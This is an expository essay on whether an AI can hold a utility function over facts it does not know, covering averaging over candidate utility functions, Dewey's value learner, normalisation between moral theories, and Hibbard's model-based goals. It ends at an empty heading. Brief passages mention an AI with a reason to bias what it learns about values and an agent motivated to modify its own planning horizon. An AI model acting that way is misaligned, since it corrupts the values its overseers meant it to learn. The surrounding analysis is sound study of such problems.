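# Can an AI have a utility function over a world it does not fully know?

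## What an agent must know to have a utility function

A utility function assigns each possible world a number, with higher numbers for the worlds an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice. An agent uses its beliefs about the world and its utility function to pick the act that it expects to produce the most utility on average. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people would want of them, has largely adopted this description. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this approach and lists among the approach's core theses the claim that expected-utility maximisation characterises rational agency. *What is ambitious value learning?* uses a more concrete model, which it assumes "by fiat" to see what follows. In this model, an AI contains an explicit utility function and maximises its expected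 value.

An AI of this sort would have to rank worlds by, roughly, what people want. But it may not know what they want, which people it serves, or what will happen to them. Whether it can still have a utility function depends on what having one requires.

### Worlds, priors and averages

A world is a complete way things could be, including the past and the future. The past is included because, as a commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out, people would prevent past suffering if they could. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes and argues against a common version of this idea, in which a world is one possible physical configuration of the universe and the utility function assigns each configuration a real number. On this view, if physics describes the world in quarks and people care about beauty, the utility function has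 to define beauty in terms of quarks. Knowing every fact about the world would also leave no uncertainty about its utility, so any moral fact that affects utility must be part of the world or follow from facts that are.

The agent does not know which world is actual, so it spreads its belief over many. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to worlds before it observes anything. (A probability that measures an agent's degree of belief also goes by the name of credence.) With each observation the agent drops the worlds that conflict with what it saw and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

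EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is an act, w runs over all the worlds, P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the agent does a, and U(w) is the utility of w. The idealised agent in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* updates its credences on its sensory input, then chooses an act with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

Suppose a woman is about to go for a walk and gives rain a probability of 0.3. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, a walk with one is worth 8 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0. Her expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 8 if she takes it, so she takes it. She can work this out without knowing whether it will rain, but she does need a number for each outcome.

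An agent also does not have to find out afterwards how much utility it got. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes someone who wants a person missing for ten years to live out a happy life, and who may never learn whether that happened. The wish is about the missing person's actual life, so a comforting false report would not fulfil it.

### The garden and the workshop

An AI must build either a garden or a workshop for Ana. It assigns credence 0.6 to world G, where she wants the garden, and 0.4 to world W, where she wants the workshop. The outcome counts as 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 if she doesn't.

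| | World G (0.6): Ana wants the garden | World W (0.4): Ana wants the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| The AI builds the garden | 1 | 0 |
| The AI builds the workshop | 0 | 1 |

Strictly, G and W are what decision theorists call states, not complete worlds, because they leave open what the AI builds. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in defining a state as a description of the world full enough to settle what every available action would lead to. Each of the four cells in the table combines a state with an act, so it stands for a complete world.

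Schipper also recommends a mechanical way of listing the states, with one state for every way of assigning a consequence to each action. Two actions and two consequences give four states, so the table leaves out the state in which either building would please Ana and the state in which neither would. The credences 0.6 and 0.4 already add up to one, so these two states get zero credence. That is harmless in a toy case, but it is a substantive assumption, and Schipper shows that a similar one can change which choices expected utility theory permits. In a well-known puzzle about bets on an urn with ninety balls, people tend to make a pair of choices that the theory seems to forbid. If the model includes a neglected state with the weight of one extra ball, the theory permits both choices.

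### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent has observational uncertainty when it has not observed enough to know which possible world is the actual one. For example, a man on his way home wonders whether there is milk in the fridge, and he could find out by looking inside.

Indexical uncertainty is not knowing who, where or when one is within a world. A hiker with a flawless map is still lost if she cannot tell where she is on it, and more detail helps only if she can match it to what she sees around her. Demski notes that even a strict physical picture of worlds usually leaves room for beliefs about where we are in the universe, in addition to beliefs about the universe itself.

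Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what an agent already knows, because it hasn't done enough computation to work it out. For example, a diner who knows every price on a restaurant bill may not know the total until he adds them up.

The AI in what follows is logically omniscient, which means that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole of it in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given series of button presses would do in a given game. No physical machine is logically omniscient. The same survey contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is too small to store even one accurate, detailed model of it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs all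 computable environments, fits Alexei's description, but it is uncomputable.

The assumption of unlimited reasoning is unrealistic, but it helps identify why an AI might not be able to have a utility function. If an AI with unlimited reasoning still cannot have one, the cause must be what it has not observed or its ignorance of its own place in the world, rather than slow reasoning. *What is ambitious value learning?* goes further and assumes the AI also has unlimited data, including the results of putting a human with false memories into any simulated environment to see what they do. This fills in much of what the AI would otherwise not have observed, and so removes a large part of the problem.

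### Unknown world, unknown values, or nothing to know

An AI that hesitates between the garden and the workshop might be in any of three situations that look much the same from the outside.

The AI may know its utility function without knowing which world is actual. This seems to be how to read the table, where the function gives 1 to a world in which Ana gets what she wants and 0 to a world in which she does not. The AI knows this rule but lacks a fact about Ana, just as the woman with the umbrella lacks a fact about the weather.

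The AI may also not know which utility function is right. Suppose it should value either gardens or workshops for their own sake, depending on which Ana wants. One candidate function assigns 1 to every world with a garden, the other assigns 1 to every world with a workshop, and the AI cannot tell which it ought to have. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives an everyday example. A babysitting robot is instructed to take the children to the park on Saturdays, and it tries to do so even when the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. The remedy is to program the robot to maximise the mother's utility function, which it does not yet know but can try to infer from what she does.

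The last possibility is that no fact makes either function right. Perhaps Ana has never thought about the plot, and nothing in her present wishes, habits or character favours one function over the other. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* raises a general form of this worry, arguing that people with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no set of experiments on them could yield one complete and consistent utility function. The essay's author replies that anyone who believes this has good reason to think that the search for the true human utility function will fail, along with every framework in which an AI optimises expected utility. The author also suggests ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and picking a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Another commenter objects that "best" is as obscure here as "true"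 was before. This seems fair, since the method presupposes a ranking and the doubt was whether any fact supplies one.

An AI's uncertainties differ in whether observation can reduce them. More observation helps an AI that does not know which world it is in. It also helps an AI that does not know which utility function is right, provided that discoverable facts determine the answer. If no such facts exist, no amount of observation will resolve the uncertainty.

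### The objection

An argument against treating an aligned AI as a maximiser of expected utility runs as follows.

1. An aligned AI's preferences depend on facts about its world, above all on what the people in it want.
2. The AI lacks many of these preference-fixing facts, and some of them lie in the future.
3. So the AI cannot write its utility function down.
4. So the utility-function treatment does not apply to it, even if it draws every logical consequence of what it knows.

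This argument is a reconstruction. Its parts are common in writing on alignment, but they usually support other conclusions. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* comes closest to the first two premises, though it is about human values rather than an AI's. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people he will never meet, so his values depend on things he will never know. He adds that more processing power would not be enough, because he lacks the data to settle these things "even in principle". A logically omniscient agent would therefore have the same difficulty. Yet Wentworth does not conclude that such a person has no utility function, and he models the person as a standard maximiser of expected utility.

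*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) supports the third step. Some designs assume that an agent can consult a built-in function that scores any world-state, which the essay calls a "utility oracle". According to the essay, such a function is incredibly difficult or impossible to build for complex goals in complex environments, so designers will have to give agents some kind of learned substitute. This is a claim about engineering, whereas the objection makes the stronger claim that even an ideal reasoner could not state the function.

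The step from 3 to 4 matters most and looks the weakest. Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later by Leonard Savage, show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it maximised expected utility. They don't show that the agent can write the function down. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a forum question whose author doubts that anyone can specify such a function in advance, grants that one exists for any agent that acts coherently enough. A defender of the objection can reply that this sense of "having a utility function" is too easy to satisfy. On a loose enough reading, every program acts as if it maximised something, as a commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* remarks, and a badly misaligned AI has a utility function in this sense as much as a good one does. Alignment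 requires more than a function that fits the AI's behaviour, because the right function has to guide its choices.

A better reply to the objection, from Wentworth, is that an agent can maximise a utility function without working it out in full, because it only has to know how utility changes with the things its own acts affect. Ana's AI can ignore the happiness of a stranger on another continent if neither the garden nor the workshop would affect it. The AI therefore needs fewer facts, perhaps far fewer, but it still needs to know Ana's wish, because that wish decides whether the garden or the workshop scores 1.

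### What may be missing

The obvious gap in an AI's knowledge is what people want. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures do not show it. In another, a news broadcast in the background shows mass graves, and the viewer ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Watching what people do also has limits. If nothing Ana does could affect a distant person's happiness, her choices contain no evidence of how much she cares about it, even if she reasons perfectly.

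The AI may also lack the concepts needed to express the goal. The forum question about pre-specified functions is how anyone would install even the simplest goal its author can think of, a utility of 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. Defining this goal in terms of atoms seems as hopeless as defining "cat" in terms of pixels. An instruction in plain English would work only if the AI already turned English into formal goals and wanted to carry them out, which is harder to specify than coffee. This difficulty is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of objects and properties used to write a model of the world or a goal. The mismatch can also run the other way. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but an AI with a better model of the world will find nothing in it that "ghosts" refers to.

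Missing concepts are a bigger problem for calculating expected utility than missing facts. An AI that wrongly gives zero credence to "Ana wants neither" still has a number to put into the formula. But suppose Ana wants a memorial, and the AI has no concept of a memorial. Carr (2015) points out that if an agent's credences do not range over some of an act's possible outcomes, the act's expected utility is undefined. Logical omniscience does not help, because it covers only what follows from beliefs the AI is able to have.

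An agent must also know which people its goal refers to. Suppose an AI is meant to build what Ana wants, and it knows that two women called Ana live in identical houses, one wanting a garden and the other a workshop. It still does not know what to build until it knows whose plot it is on. The missing knowledge is indexical, meaning that it concerns the AI's own place in the world, and a complete description of the world would not supply it.

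Finally, some of what matters has not happened yet. Ana may change her mind by spring, or have children who will use the plot more than she does. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, two commenters agree that a person may settle on different goals for life depending on which convincing moral argument they hear, so even someone's considered values today may not determine their later values. The AI can only predict facts of this kind, because it cannot observe them yet.

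### Four views

On one view, the missing facts are an ordinary unknown, like rain, and the AI can average over the candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. On another, the AI's goal can be a description, such as "whatever Ana wants", which it holds from the start and matches to something definite once it has learned enough about the world. Demski and others hold that preferences attach to propositions, such as "Ana has a garden", rather than to whole worlds, so an agent never needs to assign a utility to a complete world. On the remaining view, which is closest to the objection, missing data leave the AI's preferences partly undefined. It may have no preference between the garden and the workshop without counting them as equally good.

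## The view that missing facts are an ordinary unknown to average over

Ana's AI does not know whether she wants a garden or a workshop, but it knows how each building would score in either case. Those who see no obstacle here start by putting this conditional knowledge into the utility function, so that the AI is uncertain only about what Ana wants.

### One function for every possibility

Let t(w) stand for the preference-fixing facts in world w, that is, the facts that determine which utility function is the right one for the AI. In the example, t(w) is simply what Ana wants in w. Each possible value of t comes with a candidate utility function. U_G gives 1 to every world with a garden and 0 to the rest, and U_W does the same for workshops. The candidates combine into a single function:

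U*(w) = U_t(w)(w)

The subscript t(w) specifies which candidate to use, and the final (w) is the world that candidate scores. To find U* for a world, we look up what Ana wants in that world, take the candidate that matches her wish, and apply it to the same world.

| Complete world | U_G | U_W | U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants the garden and gets it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana wants the garden and gets the workshop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
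| Ana wants the workshop and gets the garden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana wants the workshop and gets it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

U* matches U_G in the rows where Ana wants the garden and U_W in the rows where she wants the workshop. The AI can fill in the whole last column before it meets her. Learning what she wants only rules out rows, so the column stays the same.

If this is right, the objection fails at its third step, which claims that the AI cannot write down its utility function. The AI can write down U*, though it cannot write down the number that U* assigns to the actual world. The woman with the umbrella cannot do that for her own function either. On this view, an AI that is unsure which candidate is right knows its utility function but lacks a fact about its world.

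### From one expectation to an average over candidates

The expected utility of an act under U* has the usual form:

EU*(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U*(w)

Now sort the worlds into groups according to their value of t, and call a typical value f. In every world of group f, U* is by definition the same as U_f. The sum over worlds becomes a sum over groups, and within each group a sum over its worlds:

EU*(a) = Σ_f Σ_(w in f) P(w | a) × U_f(w)

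The probability of a world in group f is the probability of the group times the probability of the world given the group, or P(f | a) × P(w | a, f). The first factor is the same for every world in the group, so it can move in front of the inner sum:

EU*(a) = Σ_f P(f | a) × [ Σ_(w in f) P(w | a, f) × U_f(w) ]

The square bracket contains the act's expected utility under candidate U_f, assuming f is true. So the expectation of the single function U* equals an average over the candidate functions, each weighted by the probability that it is the right one. For the garden this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and for the workshop 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

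The algebra is elementary, so any doubt has to be about t. The derivation assumes that t has exactly one value in every world to which the AI gives some credence, and that each value corresponds to a candidate function. Since worlds include their futures, t may depend on what Ana will want next spring, which nobody can observe today. The derivation also assumes that the AI can work out t(w) from a full description of w, which a logically omniscient AI can do if it knows the rule that leads from the facts to a utility function. The candidate functions must also share one scale, because otherwise adding their values together is meaningless.

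The requirement of "exactly one value" is stronger than necessary. Suppose Ana is torn in some world, and the right rule returns weights of 0.7 for U_G and 0.3 for U_W. Then 0.7 × U_G(w) + 0.3 × U_W(w) is still one number for that world, so U* is still a function of worlds. A world in which the facts yield no weights would be an exception.

The derivation allows the AI's acts to affect t, but the weights are the same for every act only if the acts do not affect t. Ana's wish meets this condition if the AI cannot change it. An AI that can influence what it learns about values may have a reason to bring about a particular answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) treats this problem formally.

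### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey turned the idea into an agent design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to *Value Learning*, by joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, he first argued against relying on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, because the rewards can differ from the values they stand for. His alternative resembles AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, but has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single goal.

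Dewey's agent works with interaction histories. An interaction history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations from its start up to some time. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_h P(h | h₀, a) × [ Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h) ]

Here h₀ is the history so far, h ranges over the complete histories that might follow, up to a distant horizon, and U ranges over the utility functions in the pool. For each complete history, the agent estimates how likely that history is if it takes action a. It then works out how probable each utility function would be given everything in that history, and uses these probabilities to average the scores the functions give the history.

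The inner sum depends only on h, so it is a utility function over histories. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on such designs, says that making utility functions change with the interaction history "just gives you back a utility function". Dewey's agent is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the functions in the pool depend only on what appears in the history, the inner sum equals the expected value of U* given that history.

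Scoring histories instead of worlds loses little for choosing acts, even though two worlds with the same history can differ in things that people care about, such as the fate of Wentworth's missing person. If each candidate's score for a history is the average of its scores for the worlds in which that history might occur, the agent will choose the same acts as it would by scoring worlds directly.

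The essay objects that the design works badly with shortcuts. An agent that looks only N steps ahead has a reason to modify itself to look only N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build such an agent, but it does not show that an ideal reasoner would lack a utility function.

### What it is worth to ask

So far the AI can only build. Suppose that it can also ask Ana first, that she answers truthfully, and that the delay lowers utility by 0.1.

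| Plan | World G (0.6) | World W (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the garden | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Build the workshop | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then build what she names | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The AI asks, and it would still ask if asking lowered its score by any amount below 0.4. It doesn't know what Ana wants, but it behaves as a sensible builder would, even when her answers are unreliable. If Ana names the right building only with probability q, whichever building she wants, then asking and following her answer scores q − 0.1. That beats building the garden at once only if q is above 0.7.

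The example illustrates a general result that an agent that will make good use of free information never expects to do worse by getting it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, set out conditions for this result, including that the agent's acts do not affect which state of the world is actual. They also extend the result from learning facts to refining one's values.

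All this depends on scoring plans with U*. *Value learners & wireheading* shows what can go wrong with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one favouring the home and the other the workplace, and with a little effort it could find out where you are. Under its present, undecided values, both destinations are equally good, so it sees no benefit in finding out. It will make the effort only if it judges its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

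Ana's AI would make the drone's mistake if it replaced U* with the fixed mixture

M = 0.6 × U_G + 0.4 × U_W

M gives 0.6 to every world with a garden and 0.4 to every world with a workshop, whatever Ana wants. It gives the two plans that involve no question the same values as U* does. But under M, asking Ana and then building what she names is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42, which is less than the 0.6 for building the garden, so the AI would build the garden without asking her. U* makes asking worthwhile because it distinguishes a garden that Ana wants from one that she doesn't. An AI using U* needs no special instruction to judge plans by its later values, since U* is the same before and after she answers.

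Treating the candidate functions as parties in a parliament can bring the mistake back. Suppose one delegate speaks for the garden with 60 votes and another for the workshop with 40, in proportion to the AI's credences. Ana's answer would give all 100 votes to one of them. The garden delegate expects to hold 0.6 × 100 = 60 votes afterwards, the same as now, and the workshop delegate likewise expects 40, so neither has any reason to give up much to have Ana asked. One fix is to let each delegate forecast as if her own function were the right one, so that both expect the answer to favour them.

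### A coin that nobody can look at

An agent may never be able to learn some of the facts that determine its preferences. *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, covers this case. It uses "meta-utility function" for a function like U*, which behaves as if an ordinary utility function took different values in different worlds. One such function gives eating cake a utility of 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. An agent with this function has a motive to study political history, though it will never be absolutely sure who shot whom.

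Suppose someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the box. If the coin landed heads, the right utility function is U₁, and if tails, U₂. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out how the coin landed will from then on act as if its utility function were 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂. This follows from the derivation above, because the agent expects its acts to have the same effects whichever way the coin landed, so each square bracket is the act's ordinary expected utility under one candidate. No observation can shift the weights from one half, so the mixture stays the same.

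Arbital concludes that moral uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation if it is to function as uncertainty. This is correct as a claim about behaviour, since an agent with U* and an agent with the mixture would make all the same choices. But there is still something to be uncertain about, because the coin did land one way and the agent may be acting on the wrong standard without ever learning of it. The example suggests that missing facts need not prevent an AI from having a utility function. Even when a fact is lost forever, the agent still has a definite way to choose, though it has no reason to investigate that fact.

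The destroyed coin also exposes an ambiguity in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ideal target*, which defines the ideal target of a meta-utility function as the value that the ordinary utility function has in the actual world, or else its expected value after updating on all accessible evidence. In his example, chocolate has utility 8 in worlds where the sky is blue and 5 where it is not. Anyone can check that the sky is blue, so both definitions give 8. But if the destroyed coin landed heads, the actual-world definition gives U₁, while the accessible-evidence definition still gives the equal mixture. Only the mixture can guide the agent, though U₁ would be the right standard for judging its work.

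### The problem of a common scale

Doubling every utility in world W raises the score for building the workshop there to 2 and leaves the score for building the garden at 0. The workshop's expected utility rises to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is now higher than the garden's 0.6, although Ana's preferences within each world have not changed. In W, she still prefers the workshop to the garden and would accept and refuse the same gambles between them.

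Averaging over the missing facts runs into trouble because preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions determine a utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Changing the zero doesn't affect how plans rank, because adding a constant c to every utility in W adds 0.4c to the expected utility of every plan. But changing the unit in W can change the ranking. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives an everyday example. Alice's and Bob's separate utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

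The woman with the umbrella does not have this problem because she has a single set of preferences covering both rain and sunshine. Her willingness to bet across the two determines how much a soaking matters compared with a dry walk. Ana's preferences in G and her preferences in W are separate, and neither set compares getting the garden in G with getting the workshop in W. The AI's own preferences under U* do include that comparison, so somebody has to decide it. Observing Ana will not settle it by itself, because the original U* and the doubled one agree about everything within each world.

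The choice of scale matters less when the AI can ask. If the utilities in W are multiplied by k, asking scores 0.6 + 0.4k − 0.1 and remains the best plan for every k above 0.25. The scale matters most when the AI has to act before it can learn the missing fact, or when it can never learn it, as with the coin.

One proposal is to scale the candidates using something that has value under all of them. In the discussion under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong on combining utility functions, a commenter suggests giving one dollar the same value under each of them. If Ana would pay 100 dollars for the garden in G and 200 dollars for the workshop in W, the doubled utilities are the right ones. This assumes that money matters to her equally in both worlds, which is plausible for one person but much less so for rival moral theories. A theory that gives money very little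 value would receive enormous weight on everything else, because all its utilities would have to be scaled up until a dollar had the same value as under the other theories. The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, and later concludes that the approach still seems sane for learning someone's values but not for uncertainty between moral theories.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that the choice of where two theories agree can greatly affect the result. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the mean. If we make the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true, because its stakes grow with the billions of people alive. If we make them agree about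 worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every such choice instead.

Other proposals compare utility functions by their shape, without relying on a shared good. Range normalisation gives every candidate the same distance between its best and worst options. It turns the doubled 2 back into a 1, so the garden ranks first again. It also assumes that the difference in importance between the best and worst options is the same whichever candidate is right. That would be a mistake if Ana only mildly likes gardens in G but depends on the workshop for her living in W.

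Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject range normalisation because of the following case. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. She gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

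Their tentative choice is variance normalisation, which gives every candidate the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their average. They defend it with a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories a person finds equally credible should have equal influence over that person's decisions. They report the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if a theory treats a choice as unimportant, the calculation should show it as unimportant. The objection seems strong when the candidates describe a real person's wishes, because how much Ana cares is part of what the AI is trying to serve. Equal say is more appealing when there is no fact about relative importance and one still has to choose.

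Variance also depends on which options one counts and how much weight each gets. Suppose ten buildings are possible. In G, Ana would be equally happy with any of five planted designs, including the garden, while in W only the workshop would satisfy her. Each candidate scores a building 1 if it satisfies her and 0 if not. If the ten buildings count equally, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for the garden candidate and 0.3 for the workshop candidate. Dividing by these gives the garden 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and the workshop 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33, so the AI builds the workshop. But each candidate gives all five planted designs the same score. If one counts them as a single design, six options remain, the standard deviations are equal, and the AI builds the garden.

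*Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds this sensitivity to duplicate options in every method it compares except range normalisation. With variance normalisation, details nobody cares about, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected, can also change the result, which Armstrong calls a big worry. He worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and reports that they found no method clearly better than the others in every respect.

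It also matters which options one measures the spread over. Measuring it afresh for each decision is easy, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that any such method can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three successive decisions. They prefer to measure the spread once, over all the options an agent might ever face, weighted by the agent's prior. A decision can then have higher stakes under one theory than under another, but this method requires knowing roughly where an option stands among all possible options. It also does not answer Gustafsson's argument in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that approaches that avoid comparing value between theories, including variance normalisation, can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory they find at all credible.

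The average over candidates, U*, is a coherent utility function once someone has fixed the units. But Ana's preferences within each world do not determine those units, so they have to be supplied separately.

### The rule that has to come first

The AI knows U* in advance only if it already knows the rule that turns the preference-fixing facts into a utility function. In the table, the rule assigns 1 to whichever building Ana wants, but there may be more than one way to decide which building that is. Ana may say that she wants a garden, spend her weekends in a neighbour's workshop, and turn out to be happiest with a workshop once she has had it for a year. One rule goes by what she says, another by what she does, and a third by what satisfies her. The AI might observe all three facts and still not know which of them should count.

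The algebra works equally well for each rule, including the one that makes the value of cake depend on who shot whom in 1963, which nobody would endorse. Dewey's design has the same gap in P(U | h), the probability of each utility function given the history. That distribution is meant to determine what counts as evidence about values, and the designers have to provide it along with the pool of utility functions.

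Learning more does not correct a mistake in the rule. Suppose the designers choose the rule that goes by what Ana says, and she says "garden" only out of politeness. The AI becomes certain that the garden is right. It also stops asking, because it would lose 0.1 by asking again and, as far as it can tell, gain nothing.

The AI could also be uncertain about the rule, giving credence 0.5 to the rule based on Ana's words and 0.5 to the rule based on her later satisfaction, and averaging over both. If some observable fact settles which rule is right, such as what Ana would say after thinking the matter over, that fact belongs among the preference-fixing facts. The AI then needs a further rule that Ana's considered opinion decides. If no observation bears on the choice, the uncertainty works like the coin in the destroyed box, and the AI acts forever on a fixed mixture of the two rules, with weights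 and units that its designers chose.

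## The view that a goal can be a description, matched once the world is learned

An AI that knows the rule "give Ana what she wants" but has learned nothing about people has nothing in its model of the world for "Ana" or "wants" to refer to. However well it reasons, it cannot tell which of its possible worlds satisfy the rule, so it cannot compute U*, the function that scores each world by what Ana wants in it.

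In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes writing the AI's goal as a description of things the designers expect the world to contain. The AI first learns a model of its environment, then searches the model for whatever fits the description, and scores outcomes by the state of what it finds. The goal is fixed from the start, and the AI learns what it refers to.

### How much the designers know

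Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment. In the first, they know it completely, as with chess, so they can program the model into the agent and define utility in its terms, for example as 1 for checkmate. In the second, which includes the physical world, they know something about the environment, but it is too complex and changeable to program in advance. Designers can expect the world to contain people, companies and pollution, so they can write "specifications" of these things using texts, images, sounds and tables of numbers. A specification of a person might include a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. In the third case, the designers know nothing about the environment, so they cannot define a utility function on a learned model, because they have no reason to expect any description to match anything in the model.

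This impossibility covers only utility functions defined on a model. Designers who know nothing might try to have the agent maximise a reward signal, but if they know that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do, they already know something important about the environment. They might also define utility on raw observations, but they would not know which observations are good. Hibbard claims only "a significant difficulty" for these other kinds of function. An aligned AI would not be in the third case anyway, since its designers know that there are people and that people want things.

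### From history to model to score

The agent starts with its interaction history h. A candidate model is a program q that takes in actions and produces observations, partly at random. The first step is to pick the program that best explains the history:

λ(h) = the q with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would have produced the history h. The prior ρ(q) is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves it. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the highest product P(h | q)ρ(q) is the most probable given the history.

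Hibbard gives an example of the first factor. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that flips a fair coin produces it with probability 0.125, so the coin program scores higher if it is even one bit shorter. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1, the history is about 2²⁸ times more probable under the first program, and the coin program would have to be about 28 bits shorter to score higher.

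The second step computes utility from the winning program, q₀. The program has internal states that the agent never sees. If z is one possible course of those states over time, then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z)

The last factor is the score of this history and this sequence of hidden states under the goal, once the agent has matched the description to something in q₀. Hibbard compares it with caring about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. If happy dogs score 1, unhappy dogs score 0, and they are 90% likely to be happy according to his model, u is 0.9.

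The formula is an ordinary expected utility, with hidden states in place of worlds, but it keeps only one program. Suppose Ana's wish is a hidden state within q₀. The AI then keeps its credences of 0.6 for the garden and 0.4 for the workshop, and it asks her, as before. If the two wishes belong to two separate programs with those probabilities, the AI drops the second program and builds the garden without asking. A logically omniscient agent can avoid this by keeping all the programs:

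u(h) = Σ_q P(q | h) × [ Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z) ]

This again averages over candidate utility functions, where the unknown fact is which program is true. The drawback is that the agent has to find a match for its description in every program it considers plausible, including the false ones.

### A world with one hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has an environment of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every time step:

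- s becomes r xor v with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01 (r xor v is 1 when exactly one of r and v is 1);
- r takes the value that s had one step earlier;
- v takes the value that r had one step earlier.

The agent has two sensors, which show s and v but not r. It also sets a variable a, which has no effect on anything else. Its utility is 1 when a equals the environment variable that the sensors do not show, and 0 otherwise. The designers can write this goal before the agent has a model, without knowing that the variable will turn out to be r.

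As long as the 1% event does not occur, the environment either stays at 0, 0, 0 or goes round a cycle of seven configurations:

| Step | s (seen) | r (hidden) | v (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steps 1 and 4 look the same to the agent, although r is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same is true of steps 3 and 5, and of steps 6 and 7. So a single observation often doesn't determine r, and the agent needs a model that links observations over time.

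It learns this model during a training period, in which a temporary utility function drives it to explore. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, so they cannot produce a cycle of seven. The agent can also overwrite its own sensors. When it does this for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually carries on without having lost count, so something outside the sensors must be keeping the count. The shortest model that explains all this has three environment variables. Hibbard also wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rule reproduced the observed sequence. (It turned up twice, as r xor v and as v xor r.)

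The sensors show two of the three variables in the learned model. The third is the only one that fits the description, so from then on the agent scores 1 when a equals that variable.

Hibbard argues that the agent will very likely learn the correct model, but does not claim to prove it. The rare flips of s might happen to fall on the steps at which the agent sets a to 1, and the agent would then learn a false model in which s depends on a. Even perfect reasoning would not prevent this error, because the data themselves are misleading. More training makes such a coincidence less likely.

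### Why the agent keeps looking

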